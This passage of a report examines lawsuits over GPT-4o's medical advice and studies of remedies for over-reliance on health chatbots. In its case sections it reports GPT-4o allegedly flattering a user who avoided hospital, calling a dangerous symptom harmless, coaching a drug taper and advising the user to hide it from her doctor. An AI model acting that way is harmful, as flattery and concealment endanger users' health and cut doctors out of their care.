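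California courts also generally don't let a manufacturer disclaim strict liability for injuries. A warning can help the manufacturer only if it is clear enough for the danger, and even then the company may have to fix a dangerous design. A court may give little weight to a general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes if a more specific reply contradicts it, such as one telling a user that their symptom is harmless.

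### Winters v. OpenAI

According to his complaint, Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024, after doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms for two years. That October, he asked why his thigh went numb, and GPT-4o listed some causes and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. By February 2025, it was interpreting his blood test and offering him a treatment plan. His lawyers say reminders to see a professional disappeared as he used the chatbot more.

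In June 2025 Winters became so dizzy that he had to stop preaching mid-service. Paramedics examined him and thought he was stable. GPT-4o told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and approved of his resting in a recliner. When he said people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his decision "incredibly brave". Some weeks later, when he asked about tenderness in his groin, GPT-4o said it was "not something dangerous". Within hours he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage caused by clots in his lungs.

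To win, Winters has to show that he relied on the advice and that relying on it harmed him. He has unusually good evidence that he relied on it, because the chats record what GPT-4o told him and often what he did next. But his wife is a registered nurse, and people around him urged him to see a doctor. His lawyers see this as proof that GPT-4o had more influence over him than his family did. OpenAI could reply that he had plenty of warning and made his own choice. California juries can also reduce damages by the injured person's share of the blame.

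The evidence that the advice caused his embolism is mixed. Hospital doctors blamed the embolism on his lack of movement, which fits his claim that the recliner advice was dangerous. But according to the complaint, dizziness also made it hard for him to move around the house, so he might have stayed in the recliner anyway. His doctors also said smaller clots may have caused the earlier symptoms. If so, some clots may have formed before GPT-4o told him to rest, and the advice can't have caused those.

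Winters would then have a better claim that his treatment was delayed. A hospital might have found and treated small clots in June, before the large one in July, but only if he would have gone there had GPT-4o not reassured him, and if a doctor would have ordered the right scan. The scan is less certain because the paramedics didn't spot anything urgent. His question about his groin is simpler, because new pain after weeks of sitting still is a reason to check for a clot, as it is after a long flight.

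Some of the complaint's other arguments are weaker. The lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o gave "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies, but OpenAI was describing an update that it withdrew in April 2025, before the crucial conversations. They also argue that consumers would not expect a chatbot to encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions", which has little relevance to a case about a blood clot. Finally, they cite the finding that ChatGPT Health missed more than half of emergencies, but Winters had not used that product before his embolism, and most of the misses came from a single asthma case.

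The complaint proposes that ChatGPT should end conversations automatically during medical crises. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes an earlier suit that made the same comparison as Winters, noting that OpenAI already blocks requests for copyrighted material. But a medical crisis is harder to detect than a copyrighted song, because a program can check lyrics against a known text, while dizziness can have causes ranging from a skipped meal to a stroke. Ending the conversation could also leave a frightened person with no advice. A safer design would tell Winters to call for help and keep repeating that advice when he objected.

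### Wan v. OpenAI

Wan was 31 and had taken lamotrigine for years. In January 2026, after learning she would lose her job, she worried that the drug was affecting her speech and would hurt her in interviews. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that, according to her parents, GPT-4o gave her a plan to cut her dose from 400 milligrams a day to zero in about 25 days. No doctor had recommended the plan, according to KIRO 7's *Seattle woman’s family sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT coached her off medication* (2026).

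She saw a doctor on 29 January, almost two weeks into the plan. Her parents allege that ChatGPT had advised her not to mention the plan, and that it praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured her lamotrigine level. She died on about 12 February. The medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP), in which someone with epilepsy dies suddenly and an examination finds no other cause.

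Like Winters, Wan left a detailed record. *The New York Times* found that she had raised worries about the taper at least 158 times, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026). ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors, but mostly did not. OpenAI can point to the times it did, but if that had happened one time in ten, she would have received that advice about 16 times and some other reply about 142 times.

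In 2025 she sent more than 1,500 messages a week on average, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). Most people who ask a chatbot about a side effect depend on it far less. But the alleged advice to hide the taper would be dangerous for anyone, because the doctor would have no chance to catch the mistake.

The evidence that the taper killed her is substantial but not conclusive. A test after her death found 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre of blood, below the laboratory's normal range of 3 to 14, so she had evidently taken much less than usual. According to the suit, she also had seizures as she cut the dose. But SUDEP can kill people who take their medicine as prescribed. The drug's label advises reducing the dose over at least two weeks, so 25 days was not too fast by that standard, although her parents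 say ChatGPT later accelerated the plan. Their stronger argument is that she should not have stopped without a doctor deciding whether it was safe and whether she needed another drug.

An invented example shows why both reliance and causation matter. Suppose that stopping a drug raises a group of patients' yearly risk of sudden death from 2 in 1,000 to 8 in 1,000. Six of every eight deaths among those who stop would then be due to stopping:

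share of deaths due to stopping = (8 − 2) / 8 = 75%

Now suppose there is a 60% chance that a patient who died would have kept taking the drug without the chatbot. If this is independent of the 75% chance above, the chance that the chatbot's advice made the difference is 45% (0.75 × 0.60), even though each step alone is more likely than not. Juries don't multiply probabilities this way, and in California a product need only be a "substantial factor" in the harm, not its only cause. But OpenAI can win by casting enough doubt on either step.

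OpenAI could argue that Wan would have tried to reduce her dose anyway, since she asked for help doing it. Her parents could reply that after the first seizures, someone without a schedule and constant reassurance would probably have stopped or called a doctor. The 158 worries support the parents' argument because they suggest she was never fully committed to the plan.

The parents filed eight claims, including negligence, product liability and wrongful death, in a San Francisco court on 27 October 2026. They want the court to order changes to ChatGPT's safeguards. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. According to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026), he made the same point about Nelson's death and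 added that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care".

GPT-4o's age matters to people deciding whether to trust ChatGPT now, but it is a poor answer to a claim about what happened while the model was still available. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about a day after Wan died. By then, OpenAI had been promoting ChatGPT Health for five weeks while still offering GPT-4o in ordinary ChatGPT.

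### What regulators could do

Lawsuits usually come after someone has been hurt, and they take years. Regulators can act sooner, but none of the existing rules fits chatbots well. The FDA reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, and Winters's lawyers want similar checks for health chatbots. Congress has exempted some software that advises health professionals, but not software that gives the same recommendations to patients. A company can still stay outside the device rules if its product only gives general information or encourages a healthy lifestyle.

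FDA review would also be hard to apply to a system that answers any question and changes every few months. Software with a single medical purpose is easier to test, but in a Northwestern Medicine study that Tanatarova describes, none of ten apps that check photos for skin cancer met the benchmarks for spotting worrying lesions.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive marketing without deciding whether a chatbot is a device. It has long held that fine print does not correct a misleading headline. If a company advertised its chatbot as a way to find out what is wrong with you, a disclaimer further down the page would be a weak defence. The FTC would have a harder case against an advertisement that promised only help preparing for an appointment. States can bring such cases too. Iowa's attorney general sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of deceiving parents about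 ChatGPT's safety for children, though that claim has little to do with medical advice.

A draft bill in Utah from November 2026 comes closer to the question in Winters and Wan. It would regulate AI in medical care, require providers to tell patients when they use certain systems, and set out when developers, doctors or healthcare organisations are legally responsible for harm. Clear rules would help a patient whose clinic uses AI, but they may do less for someone who asks a chatbot at home, where no doctor or clinic shares the responsibility. *AI in Health Care*, an alert about the Winters case from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, tells businesses to expect more risk from such suits, state enforcement and pending federal guidance, and to review their disclosures now instead of waiting for settled law.

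### The companies' case

OpenAI's best argument is that many people have nobody else to ask. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a ‘Dedicated Space’ for Medical Questions* reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, presented the product as a response to problems with access to care. In an October 2026 Pew survey, about 78% of Americans were also open to one of the things it offers, AI translating medical information for patients.

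Refusing to answer can also do harm. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with symptoms, a chatbot with GPT-5.5's error rates told 42 of the 50 who needed same-day care to seek it. The other eight could sue and show a jury their chats. A chatbot that declined every medical question would tell none of the 50 to seek care, and some of them would have no other source of advice. Someone who stayed at home because of a refusal would have a much weaker case than those eight, even if they suffered the same harm. Liability could therefore push companies to refuse too often, especially if courts held them responsible for every wrong answer.

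The argument that chatbots help people who lack access to care conflicts with the promise to support care and not replace it. Someone who uses ChatGPT because they can't afford a doctor has no medical care for it to support. The chatbot is their only source of medical advice, and a disclaimer telling them to consult a professional doesn't make that advice any safer. A company that says its chatbot helps these people should also measure what happens to them when it is wrong.

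Companies can reduce the most serious risks without refusing all medical questions. The physician Naheed Ali told Tanatarova that people should never use AI to stop or change a medicine without speaking to a pharmacist or doctor. A chatbot that followed this rule could still have helped Wan by explaining that lamotrigine may affect speech, warning her about stopping it, and drafting a message to ask her neurologist about a lower dose or a different drug before her interviews.

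## What has been tried to correct misplaced trust

Most remedies for misplaced trust make people warier of every answer, so they reject more of the wrong ones but tend to reject more of the right ones too. The short warnings that companies print under their chat boxes seem to do little, and fuller information about the risks lowers trust without making people more certain about when to rely on a chatbot. Telling people which answers were wrong works well in the laboratory. Chatbots that ask for missing facts also look promising, because they improve the answer instead of leaving the user to spot its faults.

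### What a good remedy has to do

A fall in trust or use doesn't show that a remedy works. Switching a chatbot off, for example, would end over-reliance on it but also deprive people of its right advice. A good remedy makes people reject more wrong advice (which raises RSR) without making them reject more right advice (which would lower RAIR).

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured both rates for three remedies. They gave 400 Americans two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test. Participants answered, read advice from GPT-4o that was right about half the time, and answered again. One group saw the plain advice. The other groups saw it with a disclaimer, with its least certain words highlighted in red, or as an argument that supported an answer without naming it.

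| Advice | RAIR | RSR | Good decisions if the advice is right 50% of the time | Good decisions if it is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 55% | 62% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 64% | 68% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 57% | 54% |
| Answer not named | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

The last two columns follow from the first two. A good decision here means switching to the advice when it is right, or keeping one's own answer when the advice is wrong, even if that answer is also wrong.

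Highlighting raised RSR by 18 percentage points and lowered RAIR by 14, although the drop in RAIR could be due to chance. If the drop is real, highlighting helps slightly when the advice is right half the time but does harm when it is right 80% of the time, because people then receive four times as much right advice as wrong. A good health chatbot's accuracy is probably closer to 80% than to 50%, as the CORA assistant's record in the dermatology experiment suggests. As chatbots improve, remedies that make people generally more cautious will be less likely to help.

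### Warnings

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short cases that the researchers had written to fit two diagnoses equally well. For each case, the student chose a diagnosis and then read an argument for the other one, presented as ChatGPT's, either with the warning prominently displayed or without it. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

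The trial doesn't prove that warnings never work. Kıyak and colleagues point out that so few students followed the advice even without a warning that there was little reliance left to reduce. The estimate is also imprecise: the warning could plausibly have halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. Because both diagnoses fitted each case, there is no way to tell whether the students should have switched more or less often, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated. The students gave the advice a weight of 0.15, half the average in an earlier meta-analysis that the researchers cite, so if they needed a remedy at all, it was probably for under-reliance.

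The disclaimer in the logic experiment did better. It came at the end of the advice and told people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem because the chatbot might not know the full context. Of the three remedies, only this one appeared to raise both RAIR and RSR, though the rise in RAIR could be due to chance. The disclaimer did not make the same participants detectably more selective when they estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar.

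One good result among several comparisons is weak evidence, and Bo and colleagues suspect that people who see the same sentence every day will learn to ignore it. In the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, general warnings had weaker and more mixed effects than the other remedies.

### Explaining the risks

Zhou and colleagues tested whether more detailed information works better than a short warning. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five conditions. In one, 116 people saw only the words "AI can make mistakes" beneath some sample conversations. The other 384 first went through a set of cards, each of which named a risk, illustrated it with a conversation about health and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. Some people got cards about the general risks of language models, and others got cards about risks specific to health. Some people in each group also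 saw cards on why the problems arise, for example that models generate text by probability.

Everyone then read the same five conversations containing real ChatGPT answers about diabetes, depressive feelings, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. People who had seen the cards rated their trust in chatbots for health information at 2.73 out of five, compared with 3.13 for those who had seen only the short warning, a moderate difference of 0.45 standard deviations (d = −0.45). Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones (d = −0.26). Explaining the causes may have lowered it slightly further, but the evidence was borderline.

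The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Average confidence in that decision was 3.85 out of five with the cards and 3.97 with the short warning, a difference that could be due to chance. In written comments, many participants concluded that people should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. A few drew the wrong lesson, including one who took an example about privacy to mean that an AI could pull up a real person's medical records.

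People's reactions depended on how much they knew about language models. Among those who saw only the short warning, the least informed trusted the models most and were the most confident about when to use them. The cards lowered trust most among the least informed, bringing it closer to that of better-informed people. Only the better-informed became more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, while people who don't enjoy analytical thinking became less confident. These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers measured knowledge with only two test questions.

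The effect also varied by task. Participants rated how comfortable they would be using a chatbot and a traditional search engine for each of five tasks, and the table shows how far the cards shifted their preference away from chatbots.

| Purpose | Shift towards search (standard deviations) | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Living with an impairment or condition | 0.30 | Yes |
| Answers to medical questions | 0.29 | Yes |
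| Therapeutic support for mental health | 0.25 | Borderline |
| Advice on a healthy lifestyle | 0.11 | No |
| Emotional companionship | 0.07 | No |

Companionship was the only purpose for which people preferred chatbots over search, with or without the cards. A factual error matters little to someone who wants company, so information about errors gives them less reason to look elsewhere.

Zhou and colleagues call the cards a corrective for miscalibrated trust, but they measured attitudes rather than behaviour. Participants never had to accept or reject an answer known to be right or wrong, so the cards' effect on RAIR and RSR is unknown. An average trust of 3.13 may have been too high, or about right for the chatbot in question. People would also probably rate chatbots lower right after reading about a series of failures, and the experiment did not test whether the effect lasts.

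Longer training hasn't clearly done better. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training. Participants scored higher on an AI literacy scale than a control group (55.2 against 51.4), but the two groups rated their ability to recognise AI persuasion about the same. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* covers a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, whose suggestions contained serious errors for a randomly chosen group. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and those who got the flawed suggestions reasoned significantly worse. The course evidently did not fully protect them, though the trial included no untrained physicians, who might have done worse still.

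### Confidence scores and admissions of doubt

A chatbot could also state how sure it is of each answer. Accurate statements of confidence helped readers in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, but later experiments with other ways of showing confidence have been less encouraging.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer, about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, and the wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a cautious sentence. Participants rated answers with high confidence only slightly more accurate than those with low confidence (3.77 against 3.62 out of five), and right answers only slightly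 more accurate than wrong ones (3.78 against 3.63).

The researchers attached high and low confidence to both right and wrong answers, so the signs could not have helped anyone spot a mistake. The experiment shows only how strongly people react to the signs, and they reacted very little. This may be partly because people disagree about what confidence means. In interviews with eight AI users, some took 85% confidence as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that matched its source. One participant thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

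*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested more detailed displays on 192 American graduates without medical jobs. Each participant answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a model that was right on four of them.

| What the display showed | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 66% |
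| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shading on uncertain words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Participants did not give their own answers before seeing the model's, so these figures are not RAIR and RSR, but they allow a similar comparison. Shading made people agree with the model more often, but none of the displays made them detectably better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This may be because models' uncertainty scores are often low even when their answers are wrong. The researchers kept this flaw because real products would have it too.

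People who saw the scores for each step were also less likely to open a link than people who saw no uncertainty (32% against 56%), and they searched the web less. They seem to have used the scores as a substitute for checking.

Plain expressions of doubt may work better. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Such phrases are easy to add, but they help only if the chatbot uses them where it is more likely to be wrong. Putting "I'm not sure" in front of every medical answer would amount to a general warning.

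### Links and quoted passages

Most people don't open the links in a chatbot's answer. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) compared several chatbots and found that ChatGPT's users checked references most often, hovering over them about 22% of the time and clicking on them about 12% of the time. Users were still mostly satisfied. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time. The two findings are compatible, because even someone who checks only one answer in 20 verifies answers some of the time.

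Links can still help. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises a second experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in which sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. *Show me the evidence* (2026) adds that participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time, and that the researchers had checked that the sources contained correct information.

Ordinary chatbots offer no such guarantee. A source that only seems to support a wrong answer can do harm, as it did when physicians using CORA gave up correct diagnoses. Chanda and colleagues warn that people may rely on a citation instead of doing the checking it should encourage.

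Design may affect how many people read the sources. In the experiment on medical questions, people who saw no uncertainty scores opened links far more often than ChatGPT's users did. This may be because the links and a search box were next to each question, though participants also had little else to do. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred short excerpts that showed exactly which part of a source supported a claim. With an excerpt, readers don't have to open the link, but they still have to judge whether the excerpt answers the question.

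### Making people stop and think

Friction means deliberately adding effort or delay so that people think before they accept an answer. A chatbot might ask for the user's own view first, hide its reply for a few seconds or give only hints. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "time-outs" slow people down before risky decisions. It reports that friction can reduce over-reliance, but that people often find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

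Friction doesn't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three kinds of friction failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy analytical thinking.

The jar experiment by Bo and colleagues shows that making advice harder to use can lead people to rely less on good advice as well as bad. One group got the reasoning behind the model's estimate but had to do the last calculation themselves. If any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, their relative self-reliance (RSR) was 43%, compared with 15% for people who got the plain advice, but their relative AI reliance (RAIR) was 67%, compared with 91%. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they took over their first answer. Some probably decided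 that working out the advice wasn't worth the trouble.

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, compared six designs with 24 people doing short writing tasks. One design made people draft their own response before the chatbot replied. Another covered the reply and revealed it for 15 seconds at a time. All six designs increased workload and the time people took. They also made people feel that the text was more their own, which matters more for an essay than for health advice. Chen and Gero had considered longer waits but dropped them because they might feel like a punishment. The study did not measure whether people accepted fewer wrong answers.

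The effect of answering first is especially hard to isolate because RAIR and RSR require everyone to give a first answer, including the people who got plain advice from GPT-4o. Many people with health questions have no view to commit to, and if they hastily guess that they only have a strain, they could cling to that guess or lead the chatbot to agree with it. A delay would also be a bad idea for someone with chest pain. Friction seems better suited to decisions such as stopping a long-term medicine, where a pause usually does little harm and a mistake can be serious.

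### Telling people when the chatbot was wrong

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to rely more on an accurate chatbot than on an inaccurate one only if they saw the correct answers. Feedback also had a strong effect in the screenshot experiment, where participants' trust in right and wrong answers differed by 1.9 standard deviations after they learned whether the answer was right. Before that, the clearest differences between confidence or source displays were only about 0.16 standard deviations. Some of the feedback effect is inevitable, since anyone would trust an answer less after learning it was wrong. But feedback works because it comes from an outside source, so people don't need medical knowledge to use it.

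A company would have to find out what happened to its users, for example by asking them a week later whether they got better and what a doctor said. One person's recovery proves little, but thousands of replies could show which kinds of advice tend to go wrong.

The replies would probably be skewed. Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 people to stay at home, and 20 of them should have gone to hospital. If 40% of the people who were fine reply to the follow-up message but only 10% of the 20 do, the company will hear from 392 people who were fine and two who were not. The advice will appear wrong about 0.5% of the time, when the true figure is 2%. Medical records could reveal some of the missing cases if users agreed to share their records, because these would include a later diagnosis even if the patient never replied.

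The company could then publish its error rates by topic, or show the relevant rate next to an answer. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study of three kinds of task, which found that describing where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately. They also found no study that compared how closely people check answers on different topics, so nobody knows whether users would become more careful about medicines while staying relaxed about recipes.

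Published error rates would help most on subjects where users can't spot the errors themselves, but the rates would need to be specific. The man with the calf would learn far more from "understates the urgency of 8% of emergencies" than from "95% accurate on health". Outside testers should do the measuring, because a company could choose questions that its chatbot answers well.

### Asking for the missing facts

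Users often leave out important facts, so many answers are wrong before users decide whether to trust them. Users did this in the trial by Bean and colleagues, and *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) found the same in real health conversations. A chatbot that asks better questions can give better answers even if users' trust in it stays the same.

*SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned people to five versions of a symptom checker built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation. Another asked all the standard questions doctors use to take a medical history, and a third asked only the relevant ones. The last two chose their own follow-up questions, and one also listed possible diagnoses after every reply. Conversations that drew out more information produced more accurate diagnoses than those the user led.

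Another approach is to prepare people to see a doctor. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google chatbot that asks about the patient's situation, explains what to expect at the appointment, and helps draw up a list of questions and a summary. In the study, 802 American adults had 866 conversations with either this chatbot or a plain one built on the same model. Conversations with the visit-preparation chatbot fitted the patient's health context 98.9% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the plain one. Both gave safe advice.

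Google was testing its own product, and Tan and colleagues leave the effects on the appointment and on patients' health to future studies. Still, this design has an advantage over the other remedies because it involves someone who can correct the chatbot's mistakes. It can't do that for people who turned to a chatbot because they couldn't get an appointment.

Sometimes the user can't supply the missing fact. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) found that seven general-purpose models often gave advice without finding out enough about the patient's situation. It warns that refusing to answer whenever something is missing would leave many questions unresolved, and proposes that the chatbot's response should depend on what it and the patient can each reliably find out. The man can tell the chatbot about his flight and check whether one calf is bigger than the other, but he can't rule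 out a clot. A good chatbot would ask him about the flight and his calves, and send him to a doctor to check for a clot.

A chatbot that asks good follow-up questions could also make people trust its bad answers more. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) cites research in which follow-up questions affected how thorough and sincere people thought a chatbot was. Developers therefore need to measure both how many errors such a chatbot makes and whether users still reject them.

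### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Effect on over-reliance | Effect on under-reliance | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | None detected among medical students; some reduction on logic questions | No clear change | Weak, with mixed results |
| Detailed information about risks | Unknown, though trust falls | Unknown, but lower trust could increase it | Good for trust, none for behaviour |
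| AI literacy training | Does not prevent it | Unknown | Weak; the physicians' trial had no untrained group |
| Confidence scores and highlighting | Reduced on logic questions, not on medical ones | May increase | Moderate, but the scores were often unreliable |
| "I'm not sure, but..." | Reduced | Unclear | Limited, and sensitive to wording |
| Links and excerpts | Reduced with vetted sources; misleading ones can increase it | Can fall with good sources | Moderate in experiments, weaker for everyday use |
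| Friction | Often reduced, but not always | Can increase considerably | Moderate, with clear costs in time and satisfaction |
| Feedback on correct answers | Reduced for inaccurate chatbots | Probably falls for accurate ones, though people also follow their occasional errors | Strong in the laboratory, untested in health products |
| Asking for missing facts | Fewer wrong answers to follow; effect on reliance unclear | Unclear | Promising for the quality of answers, little on reliance |
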